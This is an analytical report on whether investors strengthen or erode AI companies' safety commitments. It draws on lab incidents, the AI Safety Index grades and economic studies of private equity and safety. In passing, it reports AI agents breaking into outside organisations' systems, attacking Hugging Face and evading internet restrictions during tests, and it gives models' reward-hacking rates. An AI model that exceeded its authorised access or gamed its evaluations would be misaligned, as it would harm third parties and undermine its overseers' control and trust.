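Anthropic had strong reasons of its own to do this. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. Another break-in could have frightened customers and led to lawsuits. The planned listing added to the legal risk, because investors can sue a company that hides serious risks when it sells shares to the public. Anthropic also kept releasing models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September, so the pauses don't seem to have hurt its business much.

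Anthropic was more cautious about promising investors that it would slow down in future. In September, Amodei called for the industry to "pace the frontier", with outside evaluators inside the labs and coordinated limits on the speed of development. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus commits the company to the evaluators but makes the rest depend on other developers. Thezvi also thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. Lawyers write a prospectus for investors, so its tone may be a poor guide to what managers would do, but it shows which promises Anthropic was willing to make to the people buying its shares.

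In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until the end of the month. In September, after another agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused further work with its most capable models.

Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The next day, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion.

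A new model would have helped OpenAI raise money. According to *OpenAI seeks to accelerate fundraising ahead of Anthropic IPO, sources say*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, OpenAI emphasised to investors that its revenue had grown faster since the release of GPT-6 Astra. It told them that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of the year. Shelving the next version put some of that growth at risk.

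But a company that cared only about profit might have made the same choice. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the new model would have added $5 billion a year in revenue, so a three-month delay cost $1.25 billion. Suppose also that a serious incident would cost OpenAI $25 billion in lost customers, lost funding and lawsuits. The delay would then pay for itself if it cut the chance of such an incident by more than 5 percentage points. A large reduction in risk was plausible because OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company and a US senator was investigating.

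The decision is weak evidence that OpenAI resisted its investors, who may have preferred the delay because another incident would have hurt the value of their shares. A clearer test would be a delay that protected outsiders from a harm nobody was likely to blame on OpenAI. Still, the episode counts against the strongest version of the erosion claim, because OpenAI held back a product while it was losing money quickly and trying to raise capital it needed.

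### Why OpenAI raised less than it wanted

OpenAI then raised much less than its target, but press reports give reasons other than investors' reaction to the shelved model. Tangermann (2026), in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*, cites the Wall Street Journal for the shortfall and links it to heavy selling of technology shares, the industry's debts and doubts about when AI companies will make a profit. The Straits Times article describes volatile markets, rising bond yields and competition for the same investors from Anthropic's listing, and doesn't mention the shelved model.

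OpenAI's own finances may have contributed. In *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, Deutscher (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had acknowledged a slowdown in the first half of the year. The company also had more than $665 billion in commitments for chips and data centres.

The Straits Times lists growing concern about AI safety among the reasons investors became wary of technology stocks. This wariness could encourage AI companies to be more careful if investors think that careful companies have fewer accidents. But investors may instead expect stricter regulation or less demand for AI, in which case a careful company might lose funding along with the rest. These reports don't show which explanation is right.

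### Grok's sexualised images

xAI announced its $20 billion round on 6 January 2026, in the middle of a scandal. Since late December, people had been using Grok on the social network X to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared in revealing clothes or sexual poses. The round exceeded xAI's original target of $15 billion.

No major investor is known to have withdrawn or objected publicly. This is weak evidence of whether they cared, because they had probably agreed to invest before the scandal began, and some may have been legally bound to pay. A commitment first made after early January would be more informative, but xAI didn't publish the dates of individual commitments.

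On 9 January, xAI limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. Five days later, X said it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still sometimes produced sexualised images of people who had not consented.

xAI became more careful within days of raising $20 billion, but governments are a much more likely cause than its new investors. A simple before-and-after comparison would not separate the two. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by 11 January, the UK regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened another on 14 January. These officials could fine xAI or shut it out of a market, whereas Musk could outvote every investor in the round.

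### FTX's bankruptcy as a natural experiment

FTX's bankruptcy is the closest thing to a natural experiment in Anthropic's history, because it transferred a stake of about 8% to new owners for reasons unrelated to Anthropic. FTX collapsed because of fraud and missing customer money, and Sam Bankman-Fried's Anthropic shares went to investors who mostly had ordinary financial aims.

When FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, Bankman-Fried lost control of the stake to administrators whose job was to recover money for creditors. Court filings show that they agreed in March 2024 to sell about two thirds of the shares for $884 million. A company owned by Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, was the largest buyer, paying about $500 million. The trading firm Jane Street and funds managed by Fidelity also bought shares. The administrators sold the rest for about $450 million by June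 2024, with the investment firm G Squared as the largest buyer.

Anthropic's policies moved in different directions after these events. In September 2023, ten months after the bankruptcy, the company published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which included the pledge to pause. Losing its largest early backer evidently didn't stop it from making stricter promises. In October 2024, four months after the last sales, it made the policy more flexible. It extended the maximum interval between full safety assessments from three months to six, explaining that testing every three months had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. It also widened the exception for competitors, but added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

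Neither change can be attributed to FTX's shares in Anthropic. OpenAI launched ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the launch transformed the market in which Anthropic competed. By the time the shares were sold, Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, about three times what FTX's whole stake sold for.

The stake was also a poor test of influence because the shares reportedly gave neither Bankman-Fried nor Mubadala a vote. Bankman-Fried could have influenced Anthropic by talking to its founders or offering more money, but both became much less plausible after FTX collapsed in 2022. The sales in 2024 therefore changed little except who would profit from Anthropic's growth. We would expect such a transfer to have little or no effect whether funders select, enforce or erode a company's mission, so finding no effect wouldn't help us tell which they do.

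Another problem is that Anthropic's founders had some say in who replaced Bankman-Fried, although his departure was unrelated to the company. They could object to proposed buyers and had ruled out Saudi money. Even if Anthropic's conduct had stayed the same after the sales, one reason might have been that the founders had kept out investors they expected to cause trouble.

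## Safety ratings compared with funding types

Outside ratings let us compare companies instead of following one company through its funding rounds. Selection and enforcement both predict that companies with safety-motivated money will score higher than those that relied on a parent's profits or on venture capital. Ratings can show whether this pattern exists, but they can't distinguish selection from enforcement on their own.

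### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence until 3 June from company documents, research papers, test results, news reports and a 35-question survey sent to each company.

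Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then grade the companies in the domains they know best. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averages them within each domain and then averages the six domains. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed.

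Some indicators measure things other than safety conduct. One assesses a company's legal structure, so Anthropic may get credit for its trust whether or not the trust has changed any decision. Another raises a company's grade if its leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Founders who worry about extinction may attract like-minded investors and also talk openly about the danger, so funding from safety-minded investors could correlate with higher grades even if these companies tested their models no better than others did.

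Legal structure explains only part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. When we average the published letter grades, Anthropic is 0.45 points ahead across all six domains and 0.34 points ahead without governance.

### The July 2026 grades

As of early December 2026, the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* was from July 2026. The 2025 scores below come from the summer 2025 edition and the winter edition published in December 2025. An earlier edition, from November 2024, covered six companies.

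| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
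| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | F (0.33) |

OpenAI lost 0.03 points, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C because the boundary between the two is 2.3. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking its danger thresholds to its release decisions. For the first time, xAI also failed to return the survey. Judging by the letter grades, about two thirds of the fall in its rating came from governance (D to F) and information sharing (C to D), which includes an indicator for answering the survey. The scandal over Grok's sexualised images can't have lowered xAI's letter grade for current harms, which was already an F in December.

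xAI's score fell by 0.52 points between these two editions, a period in which it raised $20 billion and merged with SpaceX. The fall would fit the erosion claim, but a change of half a point may partly reflect how the institute made the index. DeepSeek's score rose by 0.65 points and then fell by 0.55 within a year, and its conduct probably didn't change that much twice. For July 2026, the institute also added a new reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

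Anthropic's score hardly changed between July 2025 and July 2026, although the company announced funding rounds totalling $108 billion in that time. This is evidence against rapid erosion, but the index may be too coarse to detect it. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- even though reviewers in the same edition criticised it for dropping its pledge to pause. They also credited it for detailed thresholds and outside reviews of its risk reports, which apparently outweighed the dropped pledge.

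### The publisher's mission and funders

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios pointed out that several of its reviewers share that concern. This helps explain why existential safety makes up a sixth of the score, even though leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover it. Including it lowers every company's average, since none got more than a D+ on it. But it doesn't explain Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, because both got a D+.

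Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models, which customers can download and fit with their own safety controls. DeepSeek also releases open-weight models, so the two companies' failing grades may partly reflect how they distribute their models. But Mistral hasn't published a safety framework, which it could do while still releasing open-weight models.

Two of the institute's supporters have had a stake in companies it grades. Musk was an early donor, but any influence this gave him did not prevent xAI from getting an F. Jaan Tallinn's potential conflict of interest is more serious, because he led Anthropic's first funding round and works with the institute, which ranks Anthropic first.

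There is no evidence that Tallinn influenced the grades. The institute says it chose reviewers who had no conflicts of interest, and those reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work and its weaker pledge. Still, the institute's staff choose the indicators and assemble the evidence, so independent reviewers don't entirely remove the concern. Another organisation's ratings offer a partial check.

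### Scores for safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of 12 companies. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management. They scored each policy from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which they took from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave higher scores to a promise that a company "will" do something than to a statement that it "may consider" it. Two researchers produced the first scores and two others checked them.

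The criteria give equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in these areas, for an average of 34%. OpenAI averaged 33% but scored higher than Anthropic on identifying and analysing risks. G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%, followed by Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and Nvidia (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%).

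These scores also show a large gap between xAI and the two leaders, but only a very small one between Anthropic and OpenAI. They reverse the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind's policy relied more on discretionary wording.

A written policy can differ greatly from what a company does. xAI promised in its policy to share test results but released Grok 4 without a safety report. The study also scored the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the pledge to pause. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its policy. The study is also not fully independent of the AI Safety Index, because the index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain, though the index's own reviewers do the grading.

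The study also covers four strategic investors in Anthropic: Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. All four have weaker policies than Anthropic. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested in OpenAI, and their policies are weaker than OpenAI's too. Strategic investors are therefore unlikely to have raised the two labs' written standards to match their own. They could still have lowered those standards, since we don't know what Anthropic and OpenAI would have promised without their money.

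### Does early safety money predict the grades?

Other companies are funded differently. Google DeepMind and Meta rely on advertising profits, DeepSeek began with money from its founder's Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, and the French company Mistral raised money from venture firms and corporations.

| Company, in order of its July 2026 score | Started | Early safety-motivated money | Main source of money |
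|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Yes | Outside investors |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Yes | Outside investors |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | Yes, before Google bought it | Parent's profits |
| Meta | 2004 | None known | Its own profits |
| Z.ai | 2019 | None known | Outside investors |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | None known | Parent's profits |
| xAI | 2023 | Disputed | Outside investors, then SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | None known | Hedge fund |
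| Mistral | 2023 | None known | Venture and corporate investors |

Google DeepMind isn't a clear example of a company without early safety-motivated funding, because Tallinn, who was already worried about AI, and Musk both invested in it before Google bought it in 2014. If we count DeepMind, the three companies with such funding also have the three highest safety ratings.

We can compare this explanation with age by looking at pairs of companies. In all 18 pairs where only one company had early safety-motivated money, that company scores higher. If we also count Musk as a safety-motivated backer of xAI, the pattern holds in 17 of 20 pairs. The older company scores higher in 22 of the 33 pairs of companies that started in different years. All six older companies score higher than the three from 2023, which all received failing ratings. Among those six, the older company scores higher in only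 4 of 15 pairs, and Anthropic, the youngest, comes first.

A company's wealth also predicts its grade less well. Google and Meta can fund their AI work from profits but score below Anthropic and OpenAI, which have depended on investors. xAI joined a group worth $1.25 trillion and then fell behind Z.ai, a much smaller company. Money may still matter for the lowest-graded companies, because thorough testing is expensive and Mistral and DeepSeek have far less to spend than the leaders.

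Early safety-motivated funding matches the grades better than a company's age or wealth does. But with only nine companies, other factors match them equally well. The five companies that answered the institute's survey are also the top five. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of that would be 1 in 126. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may raise their grades. Country may also explain the pattern, because the three Chinese companies work under different rules and none has published a safety framework.

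Google DeepMind's place in the top three fits selection better than continuing enforcement. Its early backers have held no shares since 2014, so they can't have used shareholder rights to maintain its standards after that. The founders may have kept their beliefs after the investors left, or Google may have had its own reasons to pay for safety work.

Funding by a parent company doesn't predict a particular grade. Google DeepMind scores 0.69 points higher than Meta, although advertising funds both. OpenAI, which has to raise money from outsiders, scores only 0.27 points higher than Google DeepMind.

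### Disclosure and model behaviour

Company rankings also depend on what a rating measures. Researchers at Stanford and other universities use the Foundation Model Transparency Index to score how much developers disclose about their main models. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 out of 100 and xAI scored 14, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta finished in the middle. IBM, a listed company more than a century old, scored higher than every lab with early funding from safety-motivated investors, though disclosure is only one part of safety conduct.

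The AI security company Gray Swan tests the models themselves. Its December 2026 results, reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, include reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task.

| Model | Developer | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
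| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

On this test, OpenAI and Anthropic are again far ahead of xAI, but Google DeepMind does worse than xAI. Other Google models came first on a different test, which hides malicious instructions in material a model reads. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Google funded both the model that did badly and the one that did well, so its funding can't explain the difference.

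Gray Swan isn't completely disinterested either. Its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, and OpenAI's model had the lowest reward hacking rate. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings.

### Investors with stakes in several companies

Anthropic and OpenAI now share many of their investors. At least 12 investment firms and funds, as well as Amazon, took part in both companies' largest 2026 rounds, according to the investor lists the companies published and the lead investors Quartz named for Anthropic's round. In October, sources told Reuters that the two labs were increasingly raising money from a similar group of investors, The Straits Times reported.

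The table below shows when investors joined each company. "By" means that an investor took part in that round but may have invested earlier. Anyone who still holds xAI stock now owns SpaceX shares. A dash means that the investor wasn't named in an announced round, though it may have bought SpaceX stock on the market.

| Investor | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | November 2025 | October 2024 | December 2024 |
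| MGX | February 2026 | October 2024 | December 2024 |
| Sequoia | By May 2026 | By March 2026 | May 2024 |
| Fidelity | By September 2025 | By March 2026 | May 2024 |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | 2019 | – |
| Amazon | September 2023 | February 2026 | – |
| Coatue | By September 2025 | By March 2026 | – |
| T. Rowe Price | By September 2025 | By March 2026 | – |
| Temasek | By May 2026 | By March 2026 | – |
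| Qatar Investment Authority | By September 2025 | – | December 2024 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | – | By March 2026 | May 2024 |

Nvidia, MGX, Sequoia and Fidelity have backed all three companies, so their backing can't explain why Anthropic scores two points higher than xAI. The venture firm Lightspeed even backed both the top-rated company, Anthropic, and the lowest-rated, Mistral.

Anthropic's lead over xAI in safety grades grew as the two companies came to share investors. Anthropic led by 1.41 points in July 2025, before Nvidia and MGX had invested in it, and by 2.01 points a year later, when both were shareholders. If these investors made every company they backed less careful, Anthropic's score should have started to fall, but it lost only 0.01 points between December 2025 and July 2026. Seven months may be too short for an effect to appear, especially from investors with little formal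 power.

The same investor can still have different terms and history with different companies. Amazon, for example, funds both Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of the $50 billion Amazon promised OpenAI depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. This gives OpenAI a financial reason to move quickly.

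Microsoft's history with the two labs differs even more. It had funded OpenAI and held material influence over it for six years before it pledged money to Anthropic. OpenAI was already 0.54 points behind Anthropic in July 2025, four months before that pledge. Microsoft could therefore have helped create the gap, even though it now backs both companies.

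## Measured effects of investors in other industries

Three AI companies are too few to test statistically how investors affect a company, but economists have studied thousands of start-ups, hospitals and factories. In some of these studies, they separated an investor's effect on a company from the investor's choice of company.

### Experienced investors and better start-ups

Start-ups backed by experienced venture capitalists are more likely to go public. The investors tend to credit their own advice and contacts, while entrepreneurs tend to think well-known investors get first pick of the best companies. *How Smart Is Smart Money?* (Sørensen, 2007) estimated how much each explanation contributes.

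His method uses the fact that an investor's choice of companies depends on who else is investing. Suppose a firm with 50 past deals competes with newcomers in one market and with veterans in another. It will get better companies in the first market, although its advice is equally good in both. The difference in its success rate between the two markets therefore reflects sorting (the matching of good investors with good companies) rather than the firm's influence.

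Sørensen applied a statistical model based on this idea to 1,666 investments that 75 venture capitalists made between 1982 and 1995. Chicago Booth's *How Smart is Smart Money?* reports the working paper's main figures. If an investor with no experience chose companies at random, 15.1% of them would go public. For an investor with 225 earlier deals, the rate was 38.9%. Sorting accounted for 13.8 points of the 23.8-point gap and influence for 10 points, so crediting the whole gap to influence would overstate its effect by a factor of 2.4. In the published version, Sørensen gave sorting even more weight, calling it "almost twice as important as influence".

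These results support the selection claim, but we can't apply the same split to the gap in safety ratings between Anthropic and xAI. Sørensen measured the effect of an investor's experience, not of its values. He also studied an outcome that founders and investors usually both want, a stock market listing, whereas founders may well resist a request to delay a product.

The model also simplifies the market. Its assumptions include a single investor for each company and a fixed division of the value between them, according to Schrimpf's lecture slides, *Matching* (2021). Anthropic, by contrast, has dozens of investors on very different terms.

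### What happens when investors visit more often

In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend isolated investors' influence by studying new airline routes that shortened the trip to companies the investors had already chosen. Until 1988, for example, the fastest flight from Boston to Salt Lake City stopped in Chicago. Delta then introduced a direct flight, which made it easier for Flagship Ventures, near Boston, to visit Anesta, a drug company it funded in Utah. The researchers compared the change in Anesta's patents with the change at companies whose investors had gained no new route.

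The sample contained 22,986 start-ups between 1977 and 2006. New airline routes shortened the round trip between investor and company by an average of 126 minutes for 1,131 pairs. The companies then produced 3.1% more patents, and other inventors cited each patent 5.8% more often. The chance of going public in a given year rose by about 1 percentage point. Most of the effect came from lead investors, who usually supervise a company more closely than other investors in a funding round.

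The companies' success probably did not cause the new routes. Few start-ups are important enough for an airline to change its schedule for them, and the results also held for routes that opened because airlines had merged or built a new hub. Most of the improvement came one to two years after a route opened, and none came before.

Bernstein and colleagues couldn't observe venture capitalists' visits to companies, so they surveyed the investors. Of the 306 who replied, 83% agreed that a direct flight would make them visit a company more often. But only 14.5% of those contacted replied, and all the respondents had attended one of the researchers' universities.

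The investors in this study could influence a company by spending more time with it, without gaining votes or having to put in more money. Anthropic's non-voting shares therefore don't rule out investor influence. Bernstein and colleagues found the strongest effects for lead investors, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first round. However, the effects were small, and the study measured innovation and growth, so more contact with venture investors might speed up a lab's work without making it more careful.

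Formal rights may have different effects from visits. *Venture Capital Contracts* (Ewens, Gorbenko and Korteweg, 2018 draft) estimates the effects of contract terms from more than 10,000 first funding rounds, using a model that accounts for how founders and investors find each other. It estimates that investors' board seats lowered a company's value while giving investors a larger share of it. A board seat can therefore serve its holder's aims even at a cost to the company. A safety-motivated investor would need that kind of power, because caution can be expensive, but the investors in this study sought financial returns.

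### Private equity and deaths in nursing homes

Private equity firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied how patients fared when such firms bought American nursing homes. Their data covered about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, and private equity firms bought 1,674 of them. The data also covered 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people.

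They first compared changes at the purchased homes with changes at other homes. After a purchase, the share of patients who died during their stay or in the following 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2% of the average rate. But the homes had also begun to take healthier patients, which could hide worse care.

Gupta and colleagues used each patient's distance from nursing homes to separate the effect of private equity ownership from differences in how ill patients were. Patients tend to choose a nearby home, and how much closer they live to a private equity home than to another one has little to do with how ill they are. Using only the differences in ownership that distance explained, the researchers found that going to a private equity home raised the chance of death by about 2 percentage points, or 11% of the average rate. They calculated that this meant about 22,500 additional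 deaths over twelve years. The version published in a finance journal (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) also gives the 11% estimate.

Changes in staffing help explain the deaths. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes hired more registered nurses, who handle the more medical tasks, and the increase in deaths was proportionally smaller among high-risk patients.

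The 11% estimate applies most directly to patients who chose a home because it was close, though a further analysis suggested a similar effect for the average patient. Gupta and colleagues couldn't fully correct for which homes the firms chose to buy. They found no sign that these homes were getting worse before the firms bought them, but the effect might differ at homes the firms didn't buy. They also cite less negative results, including those of Huang and Bowblis, who found little decline in quality after purchases of five Ohio chains but did not study deaths.

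The nursing home evidence supports the erosion claim more strongly than the records of the three AI companies do, because it measures harm and compares many changes of owner. But it concerns owners with full control, and most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's investors have far less power than a private equity firm has over a nursing home. Even when SpaceX bought xAI, Musk stayed in charge.

The two estimates also show how a simple comparison can miss erosion. If an AI developer tested its models less after a funding round but sold more of them to low-risk office customers, its number of incidents might not change.

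### Infections and falls in hospitals

Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) found a similar problem in hospitals. They compared 662,095 Medicare stays at 51 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with about 4.2 million stays at 259 similar hospitals, between 2009 and 2019. The rate of patient harm at the purchased hospitals rose by 25.4% relative to the others. Falls and bloodstream infections from tubes in large veins accounted for most of the increase.

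Infections after surgery doubled at hospitals acquired by private equity, from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000 stays, even though those hospitals did 8.1% less surgery (Medical Xpress, 2023). Deaths in hospital fell slightly relative to comparison hospitals, but the difference was gone by 30 days after discharge. Private equity hospitals were more likely to transfer patients elsewhere, the researchers noted in Medical Economics' *What happens to patient care after private equity acquires a hospital*. Deaths among those patients would count against another hospital or not appear in hospital figures at all.

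The researchers suggested that staff cuts might explain the infections and falls, because private equity firms had cut staff at other hospitals they bought. The researchers did not show that the firms had cut staff at these 51 hospitals. The follow-up was also short. NIHCM (2024), a summary for health policy readers, notes that only a third of the purchased hospitals supplied data for three years before and after the sale.

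As with nursing homes, the hospitals' new owners had far more control than a typical investor in an AI lab. The hospital results also show that a single safety measure can mislead, since deaths in hospital alone would suggest that private equity made patients slightly safer.

### Fewer injuries after buyouts

Some companies become safer after a private equity buyout. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and colleagues (2021) found a large and lasting fall in injuries at publicly traded US companies after private equity firms bought them. The Terry College of Business's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the fall at 11% to 15%, based on the government's national survey of workplace injuries. Inspectors also recorded fewer safety violations.

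Most of the job cuts came at workplaces where injuries were already relatively rare, which suggests that injuries did not fall simply because the new owners closed the most dangerous ones. In an earlier draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018) also found no link between the size of the job cuts and the fall in injuries, which makes it less likely that workers reported fewer injuries because they feared for their jobs.

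They also found no improvement when private equity firms bought companies that were already private. They argued that leaving the stock market had helped, because managers no longer had to worry so much about short-term results. If so, the study is as much evidence of the harm done by stock market pressure as of the benefits of private equity.

### Why the results differ

A profit-seeking owner will pay for safety if accidents cost them enough. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of harm. An owner who has to pay for half of that harm saves $1.5 million and takes the precaution, while one who pays for only a fifth saves $600,000 and does not. A stronger desire for profit can therefore make one company safer and another more dangerous.

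Employers pay for many workplace injuries through absences, insurance and staff turnover. In Blumberg's *Workplace Injuries Decline After Private Equity Buyouts*, a former private equity executive says safe workplaces improve morale, reduce turnover and affect wage negotiations. A private equity buyer may also gain when it sells the company. Cohn and colleagues found that companies with larger falls in injuries were more likely to return to the stock market, though good management could explain both.

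Nursing homes lose less when care gets worse, because the government provides about three quarters of their revenue and many patients are too ill to compare homes. After private equity firms bought nursing homes, admissions rose by 3.3% even though the homes' official quality ratings fell. Quality fell mainly at homes that got an above-median share of their revenue from Medicare.

| Setting | Who is harmed | Does the harm cost the owner much? | Can those at risk judge the danger? | Measured effect |
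|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces bought by private equity | Employees | Often | To some extent | 11% to 15% fewer injuries |
| Nursing homes bought by private equity | Patients | Less often | Rarely | Deaths up by 11% |
| Hospitals bought by private equity | Patients | Sometimes | Rarely | Harmful events up by 25.4% |
| AI developers with new investors | Users and outsiders | Depends on whether others can trace the harm | Rarely | No estimate |

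The two middle columns are judgements. None of these studies tested the explanation by comparing workplaces with nursing homes, and the industries differ in many other ways. Cohn and colleagues also studied companies leaving the stock market. But the explanation fits the direction of the results and the differences among nursing homes.

For AI developers, this suggests that profit-seeking investors will care most about harms that people can trace to the company, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But if a model helped someone make a weapon, people might never discover which model it was, or the damage might far exceed what the developer could pay. Investors who care only about profit have much less reason to pay for precautions against such harms.

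### Coal mines and the stock market

Anthropic and SpaceX both went public in 2026, so the effect of public ownership on safety matters too. In theory, it could make a company safer or less safe. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) notes that listed companies must disclose more and may suffer more damage to their reputation from accidents. But managers who worry about the share price may cut spending whose benefits shareholders can't see.

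Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety at American coal mines got worse under public ownership. The decline came mainly at mines with the largest gains in productivity, which suggests that the owners traded safety for output. It was also concentrated where shareholders probably found it hardest to judge what managers were doing, and where the previous private owner had stronger ties to the local community.

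This problem is especially difficult for shareholders in an AI company. They can see that delaying a model for extra tests costs revenue, but they can't easily tell whether the tests prevented an accident. The coal results are therefore a reason to watch Anthropic's conduct after its listing.

The comparison is imperfect because a mine that changes owners may get new managers, whereas Anthropic's founders kept control when the company went public. Any effect at Anthropic might therefore be smaller.

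### Investors who want more than profit

Institutional investors, such as pension funds and asset managers, own shares on behalf of other people. *Do institutional investors drive corporate social responsibility?* (Dyck, Lins and colleagues, 2019) studied companies in 41 countries and found that those with more institutional ownership had better environmental and social performance. Further tests suggested that the investors caused at least some of the improvement, rather than only selecting companies that were already responsible.

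One test used the global financial crisis, in which companies with high environmental and social scores proved more resilient. Afterwards, companies with more institutional ownership made a greater effort to improve their environmental and social performance, according to Bocconi University's *Institutional investors boost company's environmental and social performance*. The investors seem to have pushed for responsible conduct once they learned that it paid. Dyck and colleagues concluded that the investors also had social motives, partly because the effect depended on the investors' home country. European investors had a positive effect on the companies they owned abroad.

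These results are the best evidence here for the enforcement claim, because they suggest that investors can make a company more responsible without controlling it. But shareholders in an ordinary listed company can vote against its directors, a power that gives managers a reason to listen to them and that Anthropic's outside investors lack.

The outcome is also different, because a high environmental and social score doesn't necessarily mean a company has done less harm. Dyck and colleagues' results apply best to AI developers after an accident that costs money.

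An investor's home country may matter for sovereign funds too, but we can't tell from the study what to expect from MGX or the Qatar Investment Authority. A state might want safer models, for example, if it expects to use them in its own government.

### Money, debt and supply contracts

Investors can affect safety even if they never express a view about it. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn) starts from the premise that companies have to pay for safety measures with their own cash or outside funding, as they do for research or equipment. A company that can't raise enough may cut all three. By this argument, Anthropic's large funding rounds could have made it safer by paying for researchers and tests, even if its investors cared only about growth.

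Debt can worsen the quality of a company's services. After private equity firms bought nursing homes, the homes' interest payments more than tripled and their building rent rose by about 77%. Gupta and colleagues found that staffing and quality ratings fell more at homes that had large debts and other liabilities before the sale. Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing commitments could have a similar effect. If revenue fell short for several years, the companies could have less money left for safety research after paying bills they can't postpone.

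None of these studies directly covers an investor that is also a major supplier, as Amazon and Google are to Anthropic. The closest case is the nursing homes. Their reported net income didn't change after the buyouts, but they paid more in fees to the firms that owned them. An owner can therefore profit from a company's spending even when the company earns no more, as Amazon can from Anthropic's cloud contract.

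The private equity firms controlled the nursing homes and could impose those fees, whereas Anthropic can choose among several suppliers. Anthropic also gets computing power for its money and uses some of that power to test its models. The nursing home results would apply much more closely if one supplier gained control of Anthropic, or if Anthropic could no longer buy from the others.
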